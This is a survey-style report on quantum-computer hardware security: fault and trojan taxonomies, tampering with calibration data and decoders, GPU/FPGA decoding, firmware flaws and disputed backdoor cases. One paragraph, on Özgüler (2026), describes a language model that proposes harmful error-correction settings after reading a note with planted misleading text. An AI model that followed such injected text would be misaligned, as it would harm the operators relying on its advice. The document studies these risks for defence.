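Much of the literature on malicious quantum hardware consists of classifications rather than experiments. *Classification of Quantum Computer Fault Injection Attacks* (Xu, Erata and Szefer, 2023) groups faults by whether they occur in the quantum processor, the controller or the classical computer that works alongside it. A fault may appear as an added, missing or changed gate, or as a pulse with the wrong amplitude, duration or phase. The paper is useful for deciding what to protect, but it reports no attack.

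*Trojan Taxonomy in Quantum Computing* (Das and Ghosh, 2023) classifies trojans by insertion point and effect. The insertion points are hardware, software tools, algorithms, input data and the transmission of programs to the cloud. The effects range from lower reliability to wrong results, backdoors and a complete shutdown. The paper contains no experiments, and its numbers are only illustrative, such as a trojan-induced drop in the quality of a portfolio calculation from 95 to 60 per cent.

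A rare trigger still helps a quantum trojan avoid detection, because operators calibrate their machines often and can run small circuits whose answers they know. A trojan that was always active would spoil those results too. One paper claims that a trigger is no longer needed, since nobody can calculate the right answer to a large quantum program on an ordinary computer and a tester therefore has nothing to compare the output with. This fairly describes a cloud customer's position, but not the operator's.

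Das and Ghosh also write that detuning a qubit by a few megahertz could effectively silence it, which seems too strong. It is true for slow pulses. For a pulse that flips a qubit in 50 nanoseconds, however, van Dijk and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 9 per cent per flip for a 3 MHz error. This would be a serious fault, but calibration would quickly detect it.

*A Primer on Security of Quantum Computing Hardware* (Ghosh, Upadhyay and Saki, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in November 2025) gives the broadest account of hardware risks. It emphasises how much operators rely on third parties. For example, a calibration service may need access to both the refrigerator and the control electronics, and there is no established way to prove that it worked honestly or reported the true error rates. The paper's account of faults in control electronics is based on simulated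 bit flips in FPGA memory.

An experiment on a five-qubit IBM processor showed how interference between qubits can corrupt a result. One program repeatedly ran two-qubit gates while a neighbouring program searched for an item with Grover's algorithm. After enough of these gates, the correct answer no longer stood out from the wrong ones.

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that triple redundancy, a standard defence in which three copies of a circuit vote on the result, does not carry over to quantum computers because physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. This rules out copying a qubit in the middle of a calculation, but a user can still run the whole program on machines from three different suppliers, although that is expensive and noise alone may make their results differ.

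The Quantum Insider's *Penn State Researchers Report Quantum Hardware Exposes New Security Vulnerabilities* notes that researchers have shown many of the attacks in the survey only in limited experiments or simulations, and that vendors' safeguards may make some of them difficult in practice. In *The Quantum Security Problem No One Is Ready For* (2026), a Penn State Q&A that appeared on SciTechDaily, Upadhyay said that companies are largely unprepared but that attackers do not yet have much incentive to target quantum computers.

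Researchers disagree about whether supply-chain compromise of quantum control hardware needs a separate theory. *Toward a Quantum Information System Cybersecurity Taxonomy and Testbed* (2024) leaves out supply-chain and physical security because they largely overlap with the security of ordinary computers. That is reasonable for how someone inserts an alteration, since bribing a technician works the same way in either industry. Detection is different, because a quantum operator has to find a tiny shift in an analogue signal that drifts even without tampering.

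*QUFIG* (2026) describes each fault by the gate it affects, its type and its strength, such as the size of a rotation error. It then predicts which faults would do the most damage, so that users can protect those gates first. It addresses run-time attacks in the cloud, but the same ranking could help an operator decide which pulses to recheck after a repair. Physical tests exist for some related control equipment. *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction* (2025), for example, reports tests that disturbed the supply voltage of a chip running the neural networks that correct readout errors and decode syndromes.

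### Flaws in control software

Software on an ordinary computer directs the control electronics. In *Broken Quantum*, Blain (2026) scanned 45 open-source quantum packages for risky code, five of which he assigns to the hardware control layer.

| Package | Developer | Critical findings | High-severity findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| qua-tools | Quantum Machines | 3 | 4 |
| scqubits | University of Chicago | 2 | 9 |
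| Q# SDK | Microsoft | 0 | 15 |
| LabOne Q | Zurich Instruments | 0 | 1 |
| Qiskit Dynamics | IBM | 0 | 0 |

Most of these findings concern unsafe file loading. Python programs can save data in a format that may also contain instructions, which the computer runs when someone opens the file. A physicist who opened a tampered results file from a colleague could therefore run an attacker's program. If the same computer sends settings to the pulse generator, the program could raise a pulse's amplitude by a fraction of a per cent.

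Blain argues that a compromised file could alter pulse settings or calibration data, but he did not test this on a quantum computer. The three critical findings in qua-tools are in an add-on for interactive plots, not in the code that produces pulses. Researchers use scqubits to design qubits and Qiskit Dynamics to simulate pulses, so neither directly controls hardware. The scan shows only that a program loads files unsafely, and an attacker would still have to get someone to open a compromised file. To show that the technique works, Blain reproduced the same type of flaw from tequila, a Harvard chemistry package, and used it to run his own code.

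Such flaws can spread when one project copies another's code. XACC, a quantum programming framework from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, includes a copy of IBM's simulator and with it five critical flaws. A planted flaw would spread the same way. Simulators also help detect tampering, because researchers use them to calculate what a small quantum circuit should produce. If an attacker altered both the simulator and the controller, the two could give the same wrong answer, and comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

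Scans of public code do not cover the private software and FPGA configurations that turn gates into pulses. Malarchick graded 13 quantum computer vendors on how much of this layer they open to outsiders. IBM publishes its programming tools under an open licence but gives no public access to pulses, while Rigetti lets users write their own pulses. Some vendors use commercial control electronics without documenting how the electronics connect to their software, so a customer may know who made the pulse generator but be unable to check what it sends.

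## Tampering with quantum readout, calibration data and decoders

Operators check their pulses by measuring the qubits. If someone has tampered with the readout, the operators may "correct" accurate pulses and introduce errors. The decoder also relies on these measurements to estimate which errors are likely. An attacker who falsifies this data can therefore do lasting damage without touching the pulse generators.

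### The calibration feedback loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The control electronics measure the qubits and classify each returning tone as 0 or 1.
2. Calibration software uses many such results to estimate how each qubit behaves and how often each operation fails.
3. The software stores new pulse settings, which the controller uses from then on.
4. The estimated error rates go to the decoder, which needs them to work out which errors are most likely.

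The next measurements use the new pulses, and the loop starts again.

If a tampered readout unit reports 2 per cent of all 1s as 0s, an operator calibrating a quarter turn, which should give a 1 half of the time, will see 49 per cent instead of 50. By the formula sin²(θ/2), a pulse 0.02 radians short of a quarter turn would give the same result, so the software makes the pulse 1.3 per cent stronger. Every later quarter turn goes 0.02 radians too far, a coherent error that grows over a long program. If a technician replaces the readout unit, the pulse stays too strong until the next calibration.

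Operators can make this harder by preparing known 0s and 1s to measure the readout's own errors, and by repeating a pulse many times before reading the qubit. After 101 quarter turns in a row, the same false reading would look like an error of only 0.0002 radians per pulse. To evade these checks, the attacker would again need a trigger, so that the bias appears in some calibration measurements and not in others.

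Operators of error-corrected machines usually stop the computation to recalibrate. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), from Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to calibrate while the machine runs. The experiment used Google's Willow processor and the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a grid and repeatedly checks groups of neighbours. A learning program slightly varied more than 1,000 control settings and favoured the variations that set off fewer checks. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the logical error rate was 24 per cent lower than with fixed settings, and 31 per cent lower when the program also adjusted the decoder.

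The program treats fewer error signals as success, so a readout that hid errors would earn the same reward as pulses that caused none. The researchers ruled out an accidental version of this problem by measuring the logical error rate separately. One false signal would also affect the tuning of many settings, because each check in their experiment with a small surface code depended on about 300 settings on average.

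A continuous loop can also repair damage. The program recovered good performance after the researchers scrambled the settings, so it could probably undo an attacker's changes once the readout was no longer being tampered with.

The decoder's expected error rates can have a similar memory. Kunjummen and Taylor (2025), in *In situ calibration of unitary operations during quantum error correction*, simulated a decoder that updates its own estimates after every round:

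new estimate = old estimate + γ × (latest result − old estimate)

Here γ sets how quickly the estimate changes. If γ = 0.01 and a qubit's true error rate is 1 per cent, tampering that makes the results average 10 per cent for 100 rounds raises the estimate to 6.7 per cent. After the tampering stops, the estimate takes about 400 rounds to fall back to 1.1 per cent.

### Faults in the networks that read and decode qubits

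Neural networks now do some readout and decoding. In *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction*, Anthony Etim and Jakub Szefer tested the effect of briefly disturbing the supply voltage of the chip that runs such a network. They assume an attacker with physical access to the control electronics, such as a maintenance worker. The attacker does not need to open the refrigerator or change stored files.

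The first target is a network that reads five qubits sharing one readout line. The qubits' signals interfere with each other, so the network processes them together and picks one of the 32 possible results. Faults in its early layers did the most harm. With the best attack settings, up to 27 of 96 attempts changed the answer, compared with about 5 of 96 in most later layers. For one test input, the share of correct answers fell from about 74 to 63 per cent, and the normally rare result 00001 appeared about 14 per cent of the time.

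The second target was a decoder for a distance-5 surface code. The distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering a check. The decoder takes the syndrome and chooses a correction from a fixed list. One version handles only bit flips, and the other also handles phase errors, which change the longitude of the qubit's arrow. Without faults, both versions chose the expected correction for every test syndrome. A single voltage fault reduced accuracy as follows.

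| Layer disturbed | Bit flips only (26 possible corrections) | Bit and phase errors (51 possible corrections) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23.08% | 39.22% |
| Last | 38.46% | 21.57% |

In most of the failures, the decoder chose the same correction regardless of the syndrome. To find out why, the researchers wrote invalid numbers, such as infinity, into five of the first layer's outputs, and the decoder then gave that same correction every time. The answer was still properly formed, so its format would not have caused the calling program to stop.

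The experiment ran on a small general-purpose microcontroller. Production controllers may run these networks on FPGAs, and Etim and Szefer expect similar weaknesses there but did not test for them. They also added signals to the code that marked the start of each layer, which let their equipment act at exactly the right time. A real attacker would have to work out the timing. A trojan in the chip or altered firmware would avoid this problem and could write an invalid number without disturbing the voltage.

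In a scenario Etim and Szefer call calibration sabotage, a lasting bias towards 00001 would feed into the calibration loop and leave the machine badly tuned after the attacker had gone. They did not test this, and it would take repeated faults during calibration rather than one. Their proposed defences add little overhead. A controller can reject invalid numbers between layers, compare the answer with a simpler decoder's, or raise an alarm if many different syndromes in a row receive the same correction.

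A decoder can also fail without any fault in the chip that runs it. Lenssen and Paler (2025), in *Fooling the Decoder*, searched for the errors a decoder of the same type handles worst. In each round of a simulation, they drew 32 random error patterns and kept the one the network rated least promising. The logical qubit survived about 60 rounds on average instead of about 100,000, although most rounds contained no more than one error.

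Lenssen and Paler present this as a stress test, not a practical attack. The chance of such a sequence arising naturally is about 1 in 10^18, the search is far too slow to run alongside a real machine, and the attacker has to be able to choose which errors occur. A compromised pulse controller comes closer to that ability than any outsider. If the attacker had a copy of the decoder, they might find a sequence in advance and have the controller replay it. Lenssen and Paler consider that access plausible when a third party supplies the trained network.

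### How a decoder weighs possible errors

Many decoders contain no neural network. They compare the possible explanations of a syndrome and choose the likeliest, using an expected error rate p for each place where an error can occur. An error multiplies the probability of an explanation by p/(1 − p), compared with no error in that place. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so the decoder adds logarithms instead and gives each possible error a weight:

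w = ln((1 − p)/p)

A rare error has a high weight. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a syndrome has two possible explanations, either one error at A or one error each at B and C. The true error rate is 0.001 at A and 0.01 at both B and C. Suppose someone then changes the recorded rates for B and C to 0.1.

| Explanation | Total weight, true rates | Total weight, false rates |
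|---|---|---|
| One error at A | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Two errors, at B and C | 4.6 + 4.6 = 9.2 | 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 |

With the true error rates, the decoder chooses an error at A, which is about ten times as likely as errors at both B and C. With the false rates, it corrects B and C instead. If these are the only two explanations for the syndrome, that correction is wrong about ten times out of eleven. In a distance-3 code, A, B and C can form a line across the grid. A real error at A plus mistaken corrections at B and C then flips the logical qubit, and the next round of checks does not detect the flip.

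A smaller falsification than the one in this example also works. Reporting 0.031 for B and C instead of 0.01 is enough to make the decoder choose the wrong correction. If the decoder also updates its own estimates, as in Kunjummen and Taylor's scheme, it counts each mistaken correction as further evidence of errors at B and C, which helps keep the false rates high. Their simulated decoder did learn the true rates, but it started from uniform estimates, not from ones chosen to mislead it.

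### Poisoning the expected error rates

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-Prior Poisoning in Quantum Error Correction*, measured how much damage an attacker can do by changing a decoder's expected error rates, called its priors. In their scenario, the attacker can change the priors on their way from the calibration software to the decoder, but cannot touch the qubits, the syndromes or the decoder's code. The changes could come from a compromised calibration program, an outside decoding service, a tampered storage system or an insider.

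The paper, from September 2026, reports simulations of surface codes of distance 5, 7 and 9 with a widely used matching decoder. The researchers first changed one prior at a time to see which mattered most, and found that the most influential 10 per cent accounted for more than 60 per cent of the total increase in logical errors. They then multiplied the odds of selected errors by ten, which turns a rate of 1 per cent into about 9 per cent. The table gives the resulting logical error rate as a multiple of the normal one.

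| Share of priors altered | Chosen at random | Most influential first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.04 | 1.62 |
| 3.2% | 1.14 | 2.87 |
| 6.4% | 1.38 | 3.35 |
| 32.1% | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| 100% | 2.26 | 2.26 |

Altering every prior did less harm than altering the most influential 6.4 per cent. Multiplying all the odds by ten takes the same amount off every weight, so explanations with equal numbers of errors keep their order. The harm also depended on the size of the change. Doubling the odds of the 6.4 per cent raised the logical error rate by a factor of only 1.14, which an operator could easily mistake for normal day-to-day variation.

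Monitoring the syndromes does not reveal the attack because they are the same as before. A digital signature on the priors does not help if the attacker can change them before the calibration system signs them. Li and colleagues therefore propose a guard that checks the content of each update. PriorGuard, as they call it, works in four steps:

1. Before the machine goes into use, it ranks the priors by influence and selects the most important ones to monitor.
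2. When an update arrives, it takes a recent batch of syndromes that the attacker cannot see and counts how often the two checks beside each monitored location fired together.
3. It turns that count into an estimated error rate and compares it with the proposed one on a logarithmic scale.
4. If any difference exceeds a limit set from normal updates, it rejects the whole update and keeps the last good priors.

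If two checks fired together in 100 of 10,000 runs, the estimated rate is about 0.01. The odds implied by a proposed rate of 0.1 are then about 11 times too high, a difference of 1.04 in base-10 logarithms.

In the simulations, PriorGuard restored the logical error rate to near normal and rejected few legitimate updates. It also worked when the attacker replayed old priors or changed them slowly. Each check took about 1.7 to 1.8 milliseconds and needed less than 0.31 megabytes of extra memory. The checks would be far too slow to run in every round of error correction, but PriorGuard runs them only when the priors change.

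PriorGuard does not yet protect against an attacker who spreads small changes over many priors, including ones it does not monitor. It also relies on untampered syndromes, so an attacker who controls the readout can falsify both the priors and the syndromes that would reveal the change. Nobody has tried it on a real quantum computer.

Some errors leave no evidence in the syndromes. *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents* (Özgüler, 2026) analyses a code related to the surface code in which every qubit turns slightly too far in each round. A turn of the same size in the opposite direction needs a different correction but produces exactly the same syndrome statistics, however long the operator watches. In a simulation with 300 rounds, the standard recovery left an error of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Correcting for the right direction reduced the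 error to 0.0007, and correcting for the wrong one raised it to 0.41.

As a remedy, Özgüler proposes storing a known state from time to time, running it through the same rounds and measuring it. One outcome then appears about 65 per cent of the time for one direction and 35 per cent for the other. A separate program accepts a new correction only if these measurements show that it will still help when the machine applies it, allowing for drift in the meantime.

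In the simulated attacks, a language model proposed corrections after reading a note in which an attacker had planted misleading text. A separate program rejected the harmful proposals, but it offers no such protection if the noise drifts faster than the program's assumed rate. A conventional controller given the same measurements made at least as many useful changes as the language model, so an operator could remove this route of attack by replacing the model with that controller.

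### Calibration data from a cloud provider

Customers who rent time on a quantum computer receive their results along with calibration data, such as gate error rates and readout errors. They use this data in error mitigation, which estimates the correct answer from noisy results and needs far fewer qubits than error correction.

The provider's signature or secure connection can prove that the calibration table came from the provider, but not that it describes the machine as it was when it ran the customer's program. The provider measured the figures earlier, and the qubits may have drifted since. There is also no physical equivalent of a file's hash, because nothing in the returned 0s and 1s identifies the frequencies and pulse strengths behind them. Signing the results and the table together would prove only that the provider had sent both. Test circuits with known answers, mixed in among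 the real ones, give more evidence about the actual run.

*When Error Mitigation Makes Things Worse* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap the calibration trust boundary and examines two ways it can mislead a customer.

Zero-noise extrapolation is a common method of error mitigation. The customer runs the program normally, then at two and three times the noise, and extends the trend back to zero noise. To increase the noise, the software adds pairs of operations that should cancel, such as a turn and its reverse. But if every pulse adds an extra 0.02 radians in the same direction, each pair leaves a turn of 0.04 radians instead of cancelling. The results no longer follow a smooth trend, and the extrapolated value can be far off.

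In simulations with errors of this kind, averaging between 0.02 and 0.06 radians per pulse, error mitigation made the answer worse in 38 to 63 per cent of cases. The median error hardly changed, so a provider that monitored only the median would have missed the problem. In one case the error was 371, although the true answer had to be between −1 and 1. That value is obviously wrong, and clipping answers to the possible range would limit the error to 2. Zhang and colleagues did not test how many of the other failures would remain after clipping.

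They also ran 18 small test programs on IBM's 156-qubit ibm_marrakesh machine without adding any errors. Mitigation made the answer worse in 80 per cent of the shorter programs and 88 per cent of the longer ones. The sample is small and comes from a single session, and pulse errors may not be the cause, but the results suggest that the effects of an attacker shifting the pulses slightly could be mistaken for ordinary failures.

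The second problem affects a neural network that uses the calibration table to correct results. In simulations, it reduced the average error from 0.044 to 0.008. The researchers then falsified five numbers in the table, keeping each within the range used in training, and left the quantum measurements unchanged. The average error rose 8.1-fold to 0.067, which is worse than with no correction. A safeguard that compares three versions of the network detected only half of the cases.

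This experiment was close to a worst case. The attacker knew the network in full, and some of the false values may have been further from the true ones than real drift would ever take them. The network failed to improve results on ibm_marrakesh even with unaltered data, which makes it an unlikely target today. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiment is not evidence that anyone has compromised a provider's calibration service.

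### Decoders on GPUs and FPGAs

Whether tampering with an AI accelerator can affect a quantum computer depends mainly on where the decoder runs. Superconducting machines produce a new syndrome (a set of error-check results) about every microsecond, which favours decoding on FPGAs close to the control electronics. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines are much slower. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) puts their decoding time limit at about a millisecond, which is long enough to send the syndrome to a GPU and get the result back.

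In December 2026, Quantinuum linked Helios, its 98-qubit trapped-ion machine, to an NVIDIA GPU that decoded errors during a computation (Potter, 2026, *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code*). According to Quantinuum (2026), the computation involved seven decisions based on measurements, which gave it 128 possible paths. At each decision, the GPU's analysis of the error data determined the next operation on the qubits. The decoder ran 61,428 times and typically took 1.17 milliseconds, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026). In the most complex test, the last decoding step ran offline afterwards.

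A compromised GPU in this position could do harm by failing only occasionally. In a separate benchmark, decoding cut the error per layer of operations from 10.79 to 0.719 per cent. If the GPU withheld its correction on one layer in 20, the average error would rise to about 1.2 per cent. The operator would see a somewhat noisier machine and probably start by recalibrating the qubits.

*An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) connects the FPGA that handles the measurements to a GPU by direct memory access over a network link. A round trip takes 2.72 microseconds, compared with a reported 3.84 for NVQLink, the NVIDIA connection that Quantinuum used. Eclypsium exploited the same type of access to change a language model's answers, and a malicious device on such a link might alter syndromes before the decoder reads them. The design also lets operators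 replace the decoder entirely in software, which is useful while error-correcting codes are still changing, but an intruder in the GPU server could also replace the decoder.

Wrong corrections can be hard to trace because the controller may never apply them to the qubits. *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the GPU returns its corrections to the controller, which adds them to a running record and uses that record to interpret later measurements. A false entry changes the answer without changing any pulse. An operator who saves the syndromes can decode them again on a different machine and find the discrepancy, though by then the program may already have taken the wrong branch.

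One GPU can also control both the decoder and its priors. The method in *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) learns the machine's noise and decodes the syndromes on GPUs. NVIDIA also offers software that trains small neural networks to do part of the decoding, using synthetic data generated from a noise model the user supplies. If someone falsified the noise model, training would build the false error rates into the network's weights, and the operator would have to retrain the network even after restoring the correct calibration file.

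On superconducting machines, specialised hardware is more common. The Indian company QpiAI (2026) has attached its own decoder hardware to a 64-qubit processor and reports about 1.5 microseconds per correction cycle. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Gu, 2026) describes a neural decoder that handles a distance-19 surface code on a single FPGA in under a microsecond per round. Its logical error rate is 240 times lower than that of earlier hardware decoders of this speed.

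Gu suggests turning the decoder into a custom chip to make it even faster. The factory would then receive the finished neural network along with the chip design, which Clements and Lao's trojan requires. A decoder built into silicon would stay the same for years, and a rare syndrome or a simple counter could trigger the trojan.

Ivezic (2026), in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction's New Supply Chain*, notes that several vendors now sell the classical part of the error-correction loop, which gives operators a growing choice of suppliers. IonQ reports that a decoder running on one ordinary processor can keep up with simulated programs of up to 408 logical qubits. This removes the GPU and its firmware from the loop, but the processor still sits on a server board with its own management controller and network cards.

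## Compromises found, alleged and disputed

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in laboratories or simulations. There is solid evidence that, in practice, attackers exploit flaws in server firmware and governments have tampered with equipment before it reached a customer. Other accusations remain unsubstantiated. None of the proven cases of tampering involves an AI accelerator or a quantum computer.

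### Firmware flaws that attackers have exploited

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix each one by a set date. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), citing evidence of active exploitation. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

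Eclypsium discovered a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an outsider gain full control without a password by making a request appear to come from the server itself. An attacker could replace the firmware, restart the server endlessly or raise the voltage until the hardware breaks. AMI issued patches in March, and SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the affected brands. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a 16 July deadline for federal agencies to act. Like other BMC updates, the patch may not remove an existing implant.

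CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw but did not say who they were, whom they targeted, or what they did once inside. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to change an AI model's answers.

Reports of attacks on GPUs are even rarer. In March 2024, Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* found only one recent example, a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali phone GPUs that CISA had also added to its catalogue. As far as anyone knows, the AMI and Arm flaws were both mistakes that outsiders exploited, so neither is a supply-chain compromise.

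### Flaws that look like backdoors

In 2023, Eclypsium found firmware in hundreds of Gigabyte PC models that placed a program in Windows during start-up and ran it. The program then downloaded and ran more code without adequate security. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Eclypsium saw similarities to implants that attackers had used before, but that nobody had confirmed an attack through this route. Gigabyte worked with Eclypsium on a fix.

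The code was part of Gigabyte's own tool for delivering software to customers, so it was more likely written for convenience than for espionage. But Jeff Williams of Contrast Security, a software security company, told the magazine that a clever insider would plant exactly this kind of ordinary-looking flaw, and that it is "essentially impossible" to work out the developer's intent.

The same question arose in a dispute over a chip sold for military use. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported an undocumented access key in the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by Actel, which Microsemi had since bought. With the key and a connection to the chip's test port, they could get past the protection on a customer's configuration. They called the key a backdoor and believed the designers had added it deliberately.

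Microsemi replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass its customers' security, and that the key belonged to a factory test function that was disabled in every chip it shipped. Some early news reports blamed China, but the paper contained no evidence for that. The access route is well documented and its purpose has not been established, although a leftover test function would be an ordinary explanation.

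Accidental flaws in such chips can be just as permanent. In 2020, Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published a way to break the encryption that protects the configuration of Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs. The weakness is in the silicon, so Xilinx could not patch the chips already in use. An attacker needs the kind of access a repair technician would have to the port that loads the configuration. Quantum control electronics also rely on FPGAs.

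### Governments that tampered with equipment

A leaked 2010 report by a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA) is the best evidence that states alter computer hardware on its way to customers. The report, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), describes how staff intercepted servers and routers in transit, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on to surveillance targets. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama.

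Israel used tampered hardware as a weapon in September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the operation. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport security scanners after delivery and found nothing suspicious.

In both cases the attacker knew who the customer was, which fits the general rule that tampering late in the supply chain suits targeted attacks. The pagers worked normally for months, and the tampering became public only because the attackers set them off. An implant that occasionally changed an answer would cause no such obvious event.

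### The Supermicro reports

The best-known accusation of a hardware implant in servers is much weaker. In October 2018, *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for subcontractors' factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro server boards. The chips could supposedly reach the BMC and let in outside code. The story relied on 17 unnamed sources and said the attack affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

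Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested samples of its boards, including the type in the story, and had found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware instructor who later reviewed Eclypsium's demonstration for CNN, was one of the few experts Bloomberg named. He said afterwards that he was uneasy because the details in the story closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to one of the reporters.

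Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in February 2021 published a second story, *The Long Hack*, which said US investigators had been looking into tampering with Supermicro products for years. Supermicro also rejected that story.

The attack would have been possible. A few months after the first story, the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a small component on a Supermicro board could interfere with the BMC's firmware as it loaded. But anyone can photograph and X-ray an extra chip on a circuit board, unlike malicious code in memory. Nobody has publicly produced one in the eight years since the story, even though Bloomberg reported that the chips were in many companies' servers. This is strong evidence against Bloomberg's account, though it doesn't tell us much about whether someone tampered with a handful of machines.

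### China's complaint about the H20

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA designed to stay within US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that, according to the regulator, unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

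The regulator also pointed to proposals in the US Congress for tracking exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the statement, calls this link to US policy the most unusual part of the case. Under Chinese law, a summons is neither a penalty nor a formal security review. The US memory maker Micron failed a formal review in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

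NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that in August the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for work related to government or national security.

The regulator's statement contained no technical finding, and no public analysis appears to have found a backdoor in the H20 since. Beijing also has an economic reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. NVIDIA would deny a backdoor whether or not one existed, and its customers cannot inspect the design.

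Some Chinese buyers with good reason to worry have kept buying NVIDIA hardware. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) examined government procurement records and found tenders in which military-linked institutions asked for NVIDIA chips or equivalents. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s, among NVIDIA's more powerful chips, through a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The purchase shows that the university's management school thought the chips worth the risk, not that they are free of tampering.

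### Location checks and remote disabling

The facts about tracking exported chips are mostly agreed, unlike those in the Supermicro and H20 cases. The dispute is over whether a control function that a government demands is a safeguard or a backdoor.

A location check can work by timing a reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

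A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply can confirm that a chip is near the server. A slow reply does not show where the chip is, because a smuggler could have delayed it. Someone who extracted the key could have another computer in Singapore answer for the missing chip. The check cannot locate a chip that never goes online, although the chip's failure to reply might prompt an inspection.

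NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software now uses this principle. It runs on the customer's server and, according to TechInformed, estimates the location from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA says the software also checks the integrity of the GPUs by attestation. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That precision is enough to tell most countries apart.

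The case for such checks is that AI chips are being smuggled. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with his company's chips were being smuggled. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Smuggling also puts the buyer at risk, because the machines pass through middlemen who can open them, and a buyer who suspects tampering can hardly complain to the manufacturer.

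Remote disabling would let the manufacturer or a government switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country, rather than just learn that it had gone missing. NVIDIA argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any such switch is itself a weakness, because a hacker who took control of it could shut down hospitals' scanners or air-traffic systems. The company's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for its own agencies. Researchers found flaws in the chip's design, and the built-in access itself damaged users' trust.

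NVIDIA had a commercial reason to argue this, since suspicion of its chips costs it sales in China, but the argument holds up well against remote disabling. If a supplier could switch off every chip it sold, compromising that one supplier could stop thousands of data centres at once. The argument is weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is. A flaw in the check might reveal where a customer's servers are or let a smuggler fake a location, but it would not by itself stop a computation or change a result.

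The reporting software is still a possible way in for attackers. It runs on the server and communicates with NVIDIA, and whoever controlled its updates might be able to run other code on that server. NVIDIA publishes it as open source, so customers can examine it. Installation was optional when NVIDIA launched the service, and Wccftech reported the company's assurance that it contained no kill switch. NVIDIA's 2025 argument for software rather than hardware controls also relied on user consent. On 30 November 2026, however, the company announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

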